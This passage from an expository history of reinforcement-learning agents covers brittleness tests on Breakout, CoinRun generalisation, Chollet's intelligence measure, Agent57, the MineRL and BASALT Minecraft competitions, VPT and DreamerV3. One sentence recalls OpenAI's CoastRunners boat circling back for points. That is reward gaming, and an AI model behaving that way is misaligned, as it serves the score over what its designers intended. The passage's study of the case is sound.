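Lake and colleagues had predicted that changing the colour or appearance of objects would ruin a trained DQN's performance. Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017), in *Schema Networks*, ran a related test on A3C, the agent DeepMind had also used in Labyrinth. They trained it on standard Breakout, changed the game's layout, and measured its score without further training.

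They compared A3C with their own program, the Schema Network, which receives a list of the objects on the screen and learns causal rules, for example that a ball touching a brick of a certain colour brings a reward. It chooses actions by working backwards from a reward to the moves that would produce it. The changed games kept the same rules, so a program that had learned those rules could in principle play every version.

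| Change to Breakout | A3C, image only | A3C, image and object data | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.6 | 11.1 | 41.4 |
| Wall in the middle of the screen | 9.6 | 8.0 | 35.2 |
| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.8 | 6.9 | 21.4 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.4 | −17.5 | −0.1 |

The Schema Network scored 36.3 on standard Breakout, and moving the paddle did not lower its score. A3C did poorly on every changed version, even when it received data about the objects.

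These results are weaker evidence of brittleness than they appear. Kansky and colleagues did not report A3C's score on standard Breakout, so readers cannot calculate how far its score fell. A3C also trained on only 200,000 frames, a thousandth of the number DQN trained on in DeepMind's Atari experiments, so it may not have played the standard game well either.

Another experiment by Kansky and colleagues avoids part of this problem, because both programs trained until they stopped improving. Most brick colours gave a point and two colours took one away. During training the colours were mixed at random. In the test, all the good bricks were on one side and the bad ones on the other, so a player who understood the colours should have aimed at the good side. The Schema Network did and averaged 5.8 points. A3C showed no preference for either side and averaged −3.8, or 1.6 when given object data.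 Scores varied a lot from game to game, but the results support their view that A3C had not learned which bricks caused the rewards.

In fairness, A3C had trained with the paddle at only one height. An agent trained on many versions of Breakout might have learned to cope with new ones. OpenAI used a game of its own to investigate how many versions an agent would need.

### CoinRun and the number of levels

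*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2018) introduced CoinRun, a simple platform game with procedurally generated levels. The agent starts at the far left, and its only reward is for reaching a coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the level.

The researchers trained agents on sets of between 100 and 16,000 levels, and another on an unlimited supply of levels. Each agent trained for 256 million steps, then played levels it had never seen, without further learning. They ran this test with both DQN's image-processing network and IMPALA's deeper one.

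| Training levels | DQN's network: training levels solved | New levels solved | IMPALA's network: training levels solved | New levels solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | 99% | 67% |
| 500 | 98% | 71% | 99% | 80% |
| 1,000 | 96% | 73% | 98% | 85% |
| 4,000 | 90% | 78% | 98% | 96% |
| 16,000 | 89% | 88% | 98% | 98% |
| Unlimited | 91% | 90% | 98% | 98% |

An agent trained on 100 levels looked almost perfect in training but failed a third of new levels. Agents needed thousands of training levels to perform as well on new ones, far more than the 47 in OpenAI's Sonic benchmark. In a maze game that required memory, the gap between training and new mazes was still 12 points with 16,000 training mazes and disappeared only at about 128,000.

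Cobbe and colleagues cite 2018 experiments by Chiyuan Zhang and others in which neither sticky actions nor random starts reliably stopped agents from memorising particular small grid mazes. Sticky actions disrupt a memorised series of button presses, but an agent that has memorised a map can recover from a wrong step. In CoinRun, adding some randomness to the agent's actions did improve scores on new levels, as did several standard methods of reducing memorisation, such as covering random parts of the image during training.

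The last row of the table also provides the best reply to the objection. When a generator supplies a new level for every episode, the agent can't rely on memorizing levels, and it does as well on new levels as on those it trained on. DeepMind had trained its Capture the Flag agents on generated maps for this reason. In 2019, OpenAI extended the approach to Procgen, a set of 16 games with generated levels that includes CoinRun. But the agent with unlimited levels trained on about two million of them, and every test level came from the same generator.

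### Closed worlds and AlphaZero

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who had criticised neural networks since the 1990s, argued in 2018 that AI's famous successes came from closed worlds. In Go, the rules never change, the board shows everything that matters, and a program can play millions of practice games against itself. Little of this is true of conversation or city driving, so success in Go gives little reason to expect success in either.

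Marcus also argued that these programs owed more to built-in structure than DeepMind's talk of learning from scratch implied. AlphaGo's designers had given it the rules of Go and a method for searching through possible moves. He objected that learning was getting the credit for what this structure contributed. He did not object to the structure itself, since he believed AI needed more of it.

DeepMind's AlphaZero, from late 2017, is the best counterexample to the idea that each success needed human expertise in that particular game. A single algorithm, starting from random play and given only the rules, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, and beat the strongest existing program in each. MuZero, from 2019, learned its own model of each game instead of being given the rules, and it could play both Atari games and board games.

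AlphaZero therefore had a general learning method in the sense Hassabis had given in 2016, but each trained network still played only one game, and the search procedure was built in. François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) noted that neither AlphaGo nor AlphaZero had yet found a use outside board games. That changed in 2022, when DeepMind adapted AlphaZero to find faster ways of multiplying matrices. The problem still fit Marcus's description of a closed world, because the researchers first turned it into a game with exact rules.

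### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet, then a software engineer at Google, wanted to explain why so many impressive scores seemed to be such weak evidence of intelligence. We can infer that a person who plays chess well is intelligent, because nobody is born knowing chess and people have to use general abilities to learn it. The inference fails for a machine, because its developers can give it skill in two other ways.

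Chollet's "On the Measure of Intelligence" (2019) argues that a system can reach a high game score through prior knowledge or training data rather than intelligence. Deep Blue relied on prior knowledge, because its programmers did the thinking about chess and wrote the results into the program. To illustrate the role of data, Chollet describes a lookup table that stores a good action for each situation it has seen and, in a new situation, uses the action for the most similar one. With unlimited practice data, such a table could master any video game, but it would still cope only with situations close to those it had stored.

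He thought the deep-learning agents of 2019 were more like this table than their scores suggested. One of his examples was OpenAI Five, which had trained on 45,000 years of Dota 2 and still had weaknesses that the public found within days. This is a somewhat harsh reading of an agent that lost few of its public games.

Chollet also distinguished degrees of generalisation. Local generalisation means handling new examples of a familiar kind, and he put CoinRun in this category because its new levels come from a known generator. Broad generalisation means handling situations that the developers did not foresee, as a robot would have to do to make coffee in any kitchen. Tests with many tasks, such as the Atari games, don't measure broad generalisation if developers know all the tasks in advance.

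He therefore defined a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over a range of tasks, taking account of its prior knowledge, its experience and how much the tasks require it to generalise. In simplified notation:

intelligence = average over tasks of [value × skill × Σ P(C) × G ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)], summed over courses of training C

The value of a task is how much the tester cares about it, and skill is the level the system must reach. P(C) is the probability of a particular course of training. The sum includes only the courses in which the system reaches that level, so unreliable learners score lower.

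The other quantities are all defined relative to the shortest program that could do the task well enough. Prior knowledge is the share of that program that the system contains at the start. Experience is the amount of relevant new information the system receives in training, measured on the same scale. A slow learner may need the same lesson many times, and each useful repetition adds to its total experience.

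G, or generalisation difficulty, is the share of the solution program that would still be missing after combining the system's starting knowledge with the simplest program that scores perfectly in training. Suppose a system learns that −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". The simplest rule is "true if above zero". If the right answer for −0.1 in the test is "true", the rule fails, and the missing part of the solution counts as generalisation difficulty. If the simplest rule from training also passes the test, G is zero and so is the task's contribution to the score.

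A made-up case shows how this differs from Legg and Hutter's measure, which adds up an agent's rewards over all computable environments. Three programs end up playing the same game equally well. The first is hand-written and contains the full solution from the start. The second is a lookup table that practises until it has seen almost everything. The third is a fast learner with a little built-in knowledge and a short period of practice. The possible reward is spread evenly over each program's lifetime, and skilled play earns 90% of it. The table earns nothing in the first half of its life, and the fast learner earns nothing in the first tenth. Value and skill are set to 1, and training always succeeds.

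| Program | Prior knowledge | Experience | G | Chollet's score | Reward that Legg and Hutter count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written program | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| Lookup table | 0.1 | 1.9 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.45 |
| Fast learner | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.81 |

Both measures rank the fast learner above the table, because a slow learner earns less reward. They rank the hand-written program differently: it comes first on reward and last on Chollet's score. It would do badly in other environments, so its total under Legg and Hutter's measure could be low. But a large enough collection of hand-written programs could score well on their measure and would score zero on Chollet's.

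Chollet also rejected a single scale for all possible agents. He argued that intelligence makes sense only relative to a range of tasks, and chose the tasks that people can do. He also argued that a fair comparison requires similar prior knowledge on both sides, so he proposed tests that rely only on what people probably know from infancy, such as how objects persist and how to count small numbers. His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of coloured-grid puzzles with about three worked examples each. A later version, ARC-AGI-3, uses interactive games.

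François Chollet suggested training an agent on one existing game and measuring how much practice it then needs to learn variants that its developers have never seen. An agent trained on Dota 2 might have to learn League of Legends, for example. The Animal-AI Environment of 2019 took a similar approach. According to Voudouris and colleagues, its organisers initially hid the test tasks from competition entrants.

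Like Legg and Hutter's formula, Chollet's cannot give an exact score in practice, and the tester still has to choose the tasks and their values. Chollet did not claim that his definition was the one true definition. In *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about his paper, one speaker doubts that the everyday idea of intelligence reduces to learning efficiency but accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that a test based on one kind of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for that kind of puzzle.

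A more basic disagreement is about what people want from AGI. If the goal is a system that can do most of what people do, the amount of data its developers needed may not matter. Chollet accepted that skill is the right measure for a system that is only wanted for a known task. His argument matters most for tasks that nobody has prepared the system for. DeepMind had also included such tasks in its aims when it said that agents should adapt to changing circumstances.

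### Agent57 and the cost of a high score

Four months after Chollet's paper, DeepMind's *Agent57* (Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues, 2020) presented the first agent to beat the human reference score on all 57 games in the Atari benchmark. The best earlier agents, MuZero and R2D2, had beaten it on 51 and 52 games. They often scored ten times the human reference on those games but learned almost nothing on the rest.

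The remaining games were difficult for different reasons. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent may need hundreds of actions to reach its first reward. In Skiing, the player loses five seconds for each missed gate but finds out only at the end of the run. Agent57 dealt with these problems as follows:

1. It gave itself an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, both within the current episode and over its whole training.
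2. One network learned 32 policies, which gave different weights to this extra reward and to rewards far in the future.
3. At the start of each episode, a controller chose one of these policies, usually favouring those that had recently scored well.

The discount factor, which sets the weight on future rewards, makes a large difference in a game like Skiing. At 0.99, a penalty 1,000 steps away counts for 0.004% of its value. At 0.9999, the highest setting Agent57 could choose, it counts for about 90%. The controller could choose a high discount factor in Skiing and a lower one in games where points come quickly, so nobody had to adjust the settings by hand for each game.

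This result is strong evidence against the view that the hardest Atari games were beyond reinforcement learning. But Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues acknowledged that the human reference scores may be well below what people can achieve. Agent57 also played 90 billion frames per game to reach its final scores, which is more than 45 years at normal speed and 450 times as much play as DQN had. Each game again needed its own network. In Chollet's terms, much of Agent57's skill came from the amount of data it was trained on.

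The amount of data agents needed then fell quickly. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that a later agent, MEME, scored 861,780 in Asterix after 200 million frames, while Agent57 scored 2,778 after a billion and 763,477 after 90 billion. In Alien, MEME scored 41,049 after 200 million frames, compared with Agent57's 3,094 after a billion and final score of 252,890. In 2021, another agent, EfficientZero, had a median score above the human reference on 26 Atari games after two hours of play on each, about as much practice as DeepMind's tester had.

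DQN's 924 hours on Frostbite were therefore a poor guide to how much practice later agents would need. These gains do not refute Lake and colleagues' point about new goals or Chollet's about unfamiliar games, because each of these agents still trained and was tested on the same game, with the same score as its goal.

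## The MineRL competitions in Minecraft, 2019 to 2022

Agent57 had needed decades of play for each Atari game. The MineRL competitions, organised by a group led from Carnegie Mellon University, allowed agents about 110 hours of practice on a much harder problem: finding a diamond in Minecraft, starting with nothing. Agents could learn from recordings of people as well as from their own attempts. In 2021 a sister competition, BASALT, set Minecraft tasks that had no score.

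### The way to a diamond

Minecraft players start in a newly generated world and choose whether to build, explore or fight. To get most items, they must first obtain others. In *MineRL*, Guss, Houghton and colleagues (2019) counted 371 items linked in this way and estimated that one player would need several hundred hours to obtain them all. Earlier Minecraft research had often avoided this complexity by using small, closed maps or limiting movement to two dimensions.

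The diamond is the last item in one of these chains. In *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors*, Guss, Codel and colleagues (2019) assigned a reward to each item on the way.

| Item | How a player gets it | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Log | Hit a tree trunk until a block breaks off | 1 |
| Planks | Craft from a log | 2 |
| Stick | Craft from planks | 4 |
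| Crafting table | Craft from four planks | 4 |
| Wooden pickaxe | Three planks and two sticks, at the table | 8 |
| Stone | Mine with the wooden pickaxe | 16 |
| Furnace | Eight pieces of stone, at the table | 32 |
| Stone pickaxe | Three pieces of stone and two sticks, at the table | 32 |
| Iron ore | Mine with the stone pickaxe | 64 |
| Iron ingot | Smelt the ore in the furnace, using fuel | 128 |
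| Iron pickaxe | Three ingots and two sticks, at the table | 256 |
| Diamond | Find one underground and mine it with the iron pickaxe | 1,024 |

An agent that explores at random is unlikely to get even the log. Breaking off a log by hand takes about three seconds of continuous hitting, and the damage disappears if the player stops. The game runs at 20 steps a second, so the agent has to choose "hit" about 60 times in a row. If it had an even chance of choosing "hit" at each step, it would complete a given run of 60 about once in a billion billion attempts, even if it faced the same tree throughout. Eleven more items follow the log, and diamond is only about one-twentieth as common as iron. An episode ended after 15 minutes, or earlier if the agent died or got its diamond.

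The intermediate rewards give an agent something to learn from before it has ever found a diamond. Each item is rewarded only once per episode, so an agent cannot keep earning points from the same item, the way OpenAI's boat kept returning for more points in CoastRunners. The values rise steeply to favour agents that get close to a diamond over those that reliably collect the early items.

A complete run is worth 1,571 points, and a run that ends with the iron pickaxe is worth 547. Teams' scores were averages over 100 or more episodes, which makes them hard to interpret. An agent that makes an iron pickaxe in 11 episodes out of 100 and scores nothing in the rest averages 60 points. An agent that gets as far as the furnace in 90 episodes and never any further also averages 60.

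### Recordings of human play

Guss and colleagues ran a public Minecraft server to collect examples of skilled play. Players who agreed to take part installed an add-on that recorded the messages between their copy of the game and the server. These messages contain everything needed to replay a session, so the researchers could later render it with different graphics or label the moment when a player obtained an item.

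The resulting dataset has more than 60 million pairs of a game state and the action a person took in it. It covers over 500 hours of play, much of it at expert level, in which people tried to find diamonds or did simpler tasks such as chopping trees and walking to a target. It also includes ordinary play in which people chose their own goals.

On the simpler tasks, Guss and colleagues compared behavioural cloning with DQN, a version of DQN that trained on human play before its own, and A2C, a close relative of A3C. Behavioural cloning is the most basic kind of imitation learning. A network learns to predict which action a person took in each situation, then takes the actions it predicts.

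| Method | Chopping trees | Finding a target, reward only on arrival | Finding a target, reward for getting closer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 3.8 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| A2C | 2.6 | 0.0 | −1.0 |
| DQN | 3.7 | 0.0 | 55.6 |
| DQN with human play | 4.2 | 6.0 | 95.0 |
| Behavioural cloning | 43.9 | 4.2 | 5.6 |
| Median human | 64.0 | 100.0 | 164.0 |

After about 12 million frames, the agents that learned only from reward were no better than random play at chopping trees, although they started in a forest with an iron axe. Behavioural cloning got two thirds of the way to the human score without using the reward, though its results varied widely between episodes. Behavioural cloning did badly at reaching a target. DQN did much better at this task when every step towards the target brought some reward, and human examples improved it further. These results suggested that the best way to obtain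 a diamond would combine imitation with reinforcement learning.

### What the rules prevented

The organisers wanted better learning methods. Guss and colleagues argued that the growing amount of practice that reinforcement learning required was shutting most researchers out of the field and limiting its use in areas such as robotics. But a team might obtain a diamond without a better method, by buying more computing power or programming the steps itself, so most of the rules blocked a particular shortcut.

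| Rule | What it was meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| At most 8 million frames of the agent's own play | Winning through sheer quantity of practice |
| Four to six days of training on one standard machine | Winning through computing power |
| Organisers retrain the finalists' programs from scratch | Results that nobody else can reproduce |
| Deletion of large files from the finalists' entries | Hiding an already trained network in the entry |
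| New worlds and new graphics for the retraining | Tailoring an agent to the look of the practice game |
| No hand-written behaviour | Programming Minecraft knowledge into the agent |
| Disguised actions and inventory, from 2020 | Using the meaning of an action to simplify the task |

The limit of 8 million frames was one twenty-fifth of the number DQN had used for a single Atari game. It allowed fewer than 450 full-length attempts to obtain a diamond.

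Hand-written behaviour was the hardest shortcut to police. *Retrospective Analysis of the 2019 MineRL Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent programmed to switch to a new sub-policy once it has a certain number of logs, which the rules did not allow. A committee had to read the teams' code to find such cases, which took longer than expected. The 2019 rules also left a gap by letting teams restrict or fix actions as long as the choice did not depend on the state of the game. The top nine teams all simplified the set of actions in some way.

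The 2020 competition closed this gap by hiding what the actions meant, as described in *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Castro and colleagues, 2021). The agent now sent a list of 64 numbers instead of choosing an action such as "craft planks" or "move forward". A network that the teams could not inspect turned the list into an action, and a similar network scrambled the contents of the agent's inventory.

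Guss, Milani and colleagues (2021), in *Towards robust and domain agnostic reinforcement learning competitions*, describe how they made the disguise. An encoder g turns each real action x into a list of numbers, and a decoder f turns lists back into actions. They trained the pair to minimise

difference between f(g(x)) and x + penalty if g(x) contains a number outside −1 to 1 + penalty if f(z) is not a valid action for a random list z

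The first term makes sure every real action has a list that produces it. The last term makes sure any list within the range produces a legal action. The organisers used a different disguise in the final round so that teams could not benefit from working out the first one.

Most teams sorted the disguised actions in the human recordings into about 100 clusters of similar lists of numbers, then had the agent choose between clusters. They didn't need to know what any cluster meant. With too few clusters, rare but essential actions, such as crafting a tool, were grouped with more common ones.

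The disguise did not cover the image on the screen, and every team still knew that the game was Minecraft. Many entries divided the task into stages, which Guss and colleagues acknowledge reflected this knowledge. They suggested also training each entry on another game, which would have tested much more directly whether its method was general.

### The results, 2019 to 2021

| Competition | Teams | Submissions | Winner | Winning score | Diamonds |
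|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 47 | 662 | CDS | 61.61 | None |
| 2020 | 95 | About 500 | HelloWorld | 39.55 | None |
| 2021, research track | 59 in both tracks | 1,190 in both tracks | X3 | 76.97 | None |
| 2021, introductory track | | | WinOrGoHome | 645.55 | In 21 of 100 episodes |

In 2019 more than 1,000 people registered for the competition. The best agent, from the team CDS, got as far as the iron pickaxe, one item short of the diamond. Its hierarchical network divided the task into parts, with a policy for each. The agent stored human play separately from its own and adjusted how much it drew from the human play as training went on.

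Two other entries from 2019 suggest how much the recordings helped. The second-placed team, mc_rl, trained a hierarchical agent only on recordings of human play and scored 42.41. The ninth-placed team, karolisram, used no human play and scored 7.87. The recordings may not account for the whole gap, because the two agents differed in other ways and the top four teams all used some form of hierarchy.

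Scores fell in 2020, when the organisers introduced the disguise. The original winner scored 72.51 but was later disqualified for breaking the rules, which left HelloWorld in first place. HelloWorld split each episode into stages by the reward collected so far and trained a separate policy for each, using whichever of several imitation and reinforcement-learning methods worked best. The best entry that learned only by imitation scored 13.29, and in most of its runs it got no further than a stick or a crafting table. It still beat the best of the organisers' ready-made programs, which scored 2.94.

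By 2021 the organisers thought the restrictions were keeping out everyone but experts, so they added an introductory track (Kanervisto, Milani and colleagues, 2022, *MineRL Diamond 2021 Competition*). Teams in this track saw the real actions, and could program any behaviour they liked and train for as long as they wanted. The research track kept the old rules.

X3 won the research track with a high-level policy that chose between sub-policies, each trained on its part of the task using human play and its own successes. Its score of 76.97 was nearly double HelloWorld's under similar rules, and higher than the 2019 winner's despite the disguise. SneakySquids came third by starting, unusually, from GPT-2, a language model trained on text and not on Minecraft's controls. The team trained it further to predict human players' actions, and found that it learned faster and scored higher than a similar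 network that had not been trained on text.

Agents in the introductory track found the first diamonds. WinOrGoHome gave its agent 20 hand-picked actions, blocked those that made no sense at the time, and designed more detailed rewards. The agent then trained by reinforcement learning on 2.5 billion frames, which is over 300 times the research track's limit and about four years of play at normal speed. X3, which placed second in the introductory track, programmed almost everything by hand and used a learned policy only for chopping trees. Its agent made an iron pickaxe in 70% of runs and found a diamond in 10%.

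Kanervisto and colleagues explain the difference between the tracks partly by how rarely an agent has to perform some crucial actions. To make a wooden pickaxe, an agent has to put down the crafting table, look at it and choose the right crafting action. It needs to do this only once in an episode, so a learner sees few examples among thousands of steps of walking and digging. Many research-track runs stopped at this point, though a programmer can handle it with a single "if" statement. Learned policies did better at recognising and approaching trees, because it is hard to write rules for doing so.

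Chollet's definition of intelligence, which gives less credit for skill that comes from prior knowledge and experience, fits the two tracks closely. WinOrGoHome scored 645.55 in the track where it could add as much of both as it liked, and 22.97 in the research track, where it relied on imitation alone. The 21 diamonds showed that reinforcement learning could complete the task. X3's score of 76.97 is stronger evidence of efficient learning, though it was still only about a twentieth of the maximum.

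### BASALT

A program can easily recognise and count diamonds, but many things that people want are harder to measure. In *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021) wanted to study how agents could learn what people intend when nobody can express it as a reward. In their view, a reward function should be treated as evidence of what its designer wants, and that evidence may be flawed or incomplete. Reinforcement learning instead treats the reward function as definitive in every situation, including ones the designer never considered.

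They also chose Minecraft because it allows so many goals that an agent cannot guess which one a person has in mind. Researchers usually tested methods for learning from people in games such as Atari's, where the game itself reveals the goal. In many of these games, a player who does the wrong thing soon dies, so even agents driven purely by curiosity, with no access to the score, can score well.

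BASALT had four tasks, each described in a short paragraph of English:

- Find a cave, without digging down to one from the surface.
- Build a beautiful waterfall in the mountains, then take a scenic picture of it.
- Build an animal pen next to a village house, with at least two animals of one kind inside, and do no harm to the village.
- Build a new house in the style of the village, again without harming it, and give a brief tour.

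People can easily apply words like "beautiful", "style" and "harm", but it is very hard to turn them into a formula. The picture was the agent's view when it ended the episode.

The rules were much looser than for the diamond task. Teams could use almost any method, including hand-written behaviour, but could not extract extra data from inside the game. They received recordings of people doing each task. When the organisers retrained the leading entries, each was allowed four days of computing and up to ten hours of feedback from human helpers.

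### How people judged the agents

A judge read the task description, watched videos of two agents attempting the task in the same world, and chose the better one. From thousands of such choices, a system called TrueSkill worked out a rating for each agent. It is similar to the Elo system, but it also tracks how uncertain each rating is. The organisers then put the four tasks on a common scale:

task score = (agent's rating − average rating) ÷ (standard deviation of the ratings, or 1 if that is larger)

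An agent's final score was the average of its four task scores. Setting a minimum of 1 for the standard deviation matters when all the agents are about equally bad at a task. Suppose three agents have ratings of 25.1, 25.0 and 24.9 on the house task. Their standard deviation is about 0.08, and dividing by it would turn a trivial lead of 0.1 into a lead of 1.2, enough to decide the competition. With the minimum, the lead stays at 0.1.

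Scores of this kind only compare agents with one another. They do not measure whether any agent built a house, and they cannot be compared across years. They are also noisy. Judges called 80% of the comparisons a draw in 2021, and between 28% and 44% in 2022, depending on the task. The organisers had switched from a small group of contractors to workers on an online platform as judges, so the agents may not have been the only reason for the drop.

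### The winners and the human players

In 2021 the top three teams finished close together, scoring 0.67, 0.61 and 0.55. Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) write in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback* that the order might have changed if the judging had been repeated. The winner, KAIROS, wrote a program that switched between sub-tasks. It used one network, trained on about 82,000 labelled images, to recognise caves, water and animals, and another, trained on the recordings, to walk to a suitable place. Obsidian, in second place, used one imitation method for all four tasks, with few changes.

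NotYourRL came third after trying an approach closer to what the organisers had in mind. The team trained a network to predict which of two clips a person would prefer, planning to use its predictions as a reward. For lack of time, the team generated the preferences by rule, ranking human play above the agent's, the agent's above random play, and later clips above earlier ones. The network learned to predict these preferences with over 80% accuracy, but the agent did not visibly improve, so the team submitted a version that only imitated human play. None of the top teams used the ten hours of human feedback. All the entries scored about the same on the house task, and even at finding caves, the best were far less reliable than people.

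The 2022 entrants had a better starting point because OpenAI supplied VPT, a model that had already learned to move around Minecraft from videos of people playing. Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, count 63 teams and 504 submissions, up from 37 and 271. This time the judges also saw videos of two skilled human players and of an agent that acted at random. Among other questions, they answered which player seemed more human.

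Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, also report how long experienced players took over each task.

| Task | Time limit | Average human time | Best entry's score, 2022 | Weaker human player's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cave | 3 minutes | 1.0 minute | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| Waterfall | 5 minutes | 1.4 minutes | 1.21 | 1.94 |
| Animal pen | 5 minutes | 2.0 minutes | 0.28 | 2.46 |
| House | 12 minutes | 6.5 minutes | 1.11 | 2.28 |

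GoUp won with an average of 0.73, ahead of UniTeam with 0.13 and voggite with 0.06. Random play scored −1.35 and the organisers' own imitation program −0.32. The two human players scored 2.17 and 2.43, well above GoUp. Both were members of the research team and knew the tasks well, but an ordinary Minecraft player can do the tasks in a few minutes.

GoUp also combined learning with programming. The team noticed that every task involved walking around, looking for a target and then doing something there. Its agent used VPT to walk and networks trained on labelled images to look for caves, animals and flat ground. Programmed sequences of actions built the pillars, walls and doors of the house. UniTeam's agent searched the recordings for the situation most like its own and copied what the person had done next. It searched again when the two situations diverged, or after 128 steps at most.

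KAIROS, the 2021 winner, followed the organisers' aim more closely in 2022. During training, people compared videos of its agent, and the agent learned a reward from their choices. It scored −0.36, slightly below the organisers' program, but won a research prize. Because the four tasks were known in advance and any method was allowed, the ranking mostly measured what a team could build for them. It gave little evidence that agents could already learn such tasks from human feedback.

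Milani and colleagues found from the judges' answers to more detailed questions that GoUp's agent made waterfalls almost as often as the human players did, but was much worse at choosing a good location and taking a good picture. With a reward for each waterfall, the agent would have scored nearly as well as the human players.

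## How trained agents reached the Minecraft diamond, 2022 to 2025

The VPT model that teams used in the 2022 BASALT competition came from an OpenAI project to teach an agent to play Minecraft from online video. OpenAI's best agent mined a diamond in almost a fifth of its ten-minute episodes. Google DeepMind later reached the diamond in 2023 with DreamerV3, which used no human data, and in 2025 with Dreamer 4, which had no practice in the game. Both found diamonds in fewer than one episode in a hundred, though under very different conditions.

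### Labelling online video

Imitation learning requires a record of the action a person took at each moment. The MineRL dataset had such records for about 500 hours of play. Far more Minecraft play is available in online videos, but these don't show the player's key presses and mouse movements. Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, used a network called an inverse dynamics model to infer them from the video.

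Inferring a player's actions from recorded video is much easier than imitating the player, because the network can use later frames. If the view swings left in the next few frames, the player must have moved the mouse left. An imitator has to choose an action before seeing its result, so it has to guess what a player would be trying to do. The inverse dynamics model processed 128 frames at a time, or about six seconds. The researchers kept only its predictions for the middle 64 frames, which had enough video on both sides.

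They trained the agent in five stages:

1. Contractors, paid $20 an hour, recorded 1,962 hours of play along with their key presses and mouse movements. The inverse dynamics model trained on these recordings. On held-out recordings, it got 90.6% of key presses right and accounted for 97% of the variation in mouse movement.
2. A web search found about 270,000 hours of Minecraft video. The researchers filtered out other game modes and footage with logos or the player's face on the screen, which left about 70,000 hours.
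3. The inverse dynamics model labelled those 70,000 hours, and a policy network learned to predict the labelled actions. This took nine days on 720 graphics processors.
4. The policy trained further on about 3,000 hours of video from the first minutes of new games.
5. The policy practised in Minecraft itself, by reinforcement learning.

The labelled recordings were a small part of the cost. When Baker and colleagues trained inverse dynamics models on different amounts of data, the resulting policies hardly improved beyond 100 hours of recordings, which would have cost about $2,000.

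The policy from the third stage, trained only by imitation, could chop trees, swim and hunt animals, but it made an average of 0.19 crafting tables in an hour of play, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. Early versions also copied and exaggerated people's idleness, often doing nothing 95% of the time when people press nothing about 35% of the time, so the researchers removed idle frames from the training data.

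### Practice without forgetting

In the last stage, the agent earned rewards for the items on the way to a diamond pickaxe, which requires three diamonds. An agent that started this stage with a random policy earned almost nothing and never learned to collect logs reliably. Starting from imitation helped, but while reinforcement learning was improving the agent's tree-chopping, it could erase what the network had learned from the videos about smelting iron. This could happen because smelting earns nothing until the agent has a furnace and ore.

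Baker and colleagues therefore added a penalty for moving away from the imitation policy:

penalty = ρ × KL(imitation policy, current policy)

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far two sets of probabilities differ, which DeepMind had also used in its Capture the Flag agent. The weight ρ started at 0.2 and shrank by 0.05% after each of about 4,000 rounds of training, ending at about 0.03. The penalty also meant that the agent tended to do what a person might do, instead of pressing random keys, when it had not yet learned which action was best. Without the penalty, the agent learned to obtain only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables.

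With all five stages, the agent did about as well as the contractors at obtaining a diamond but worse at making the pickaxe.

| Item obtained within ten minutes | OpenAI's agent | Contractors |
|---|---|---|
| Iron pickaxe | Over 80% | 57% |
| Diamond | Almost 20% | 15% |
| Diamond pickaxe | 2.5% | 12% |

The comparison probably favours the agent a little. The contractors had 20 minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, but the table counts only what they had obtained after ten, and the agent had trained in ten-minute episodes. It had also practised for over 20 years of game time, in addition to learning from the video. Still, it used a keyboard and mouse and had to drag items around the crafting menus as people do, while the MineRL agents had ready-made crafting actions.

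### DreamerV3's world model

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, an agent that used no human play and far less practice than OpenAI's agent, which needed huge amounts of both. DreamerV3 learns a world model, which predicts what the game will do next, and trains its policy on those predictions. A revised version, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), appeared in *Nature*.

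A single image leaves out much of what matters, such as what is behind the player, so the world model carries a memory from step to step. During real play it works as follows:

1. A recurrent network updates the memory, using the old memory, a compact code for the previous image and the action just taken.
2. Before the new image arrives, a predictor guesses its code from the memory alone.
3. An encoder produces the actual code from the new image and the memory.
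4. Other parts of the network use the memory and the code to reconstruct the image and to predict the reward and whether the episode continues.

Training brings the guesses in step 2 closer to the codes in step 3. Once the guesses are good enough, the model can run without the game, using each guessed code in place of a real one. Researchers call this imagination, though the model does not need to generate images.

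For practice, DreamerV3 starts from a moment in its stored play. The actor, which is the policy, picks an action, the world model predicts the result and the reward, and the actor picks again. Each imagined sequence lasts only 16 steps, which is less than a second of Minecraft. A diamond takes an experienced player about 20 minutes, so the agent relies on a critic to estimate the rewards that lie beyond the end of the sequence. As long as the episode continues, the return at each step is

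return = predicted reward + 0.997 × (0.05 × critic's estimate + 0.95 × return at the next step)

Suppose a sequence ends in a situation that the critic values at 3. At the step before, the critic's estimate is 2 and the model predicts a reward of 1 for making a stone pickaxe. The return at that step is 1 + 0.997 × (0.1 + 2.85), or about 3.9. Because this is higher than the estimate of 2, training makes the action more likely and raises the estimate. Over many such sequences, the value of a later item spreads back to the actions that lead to it.

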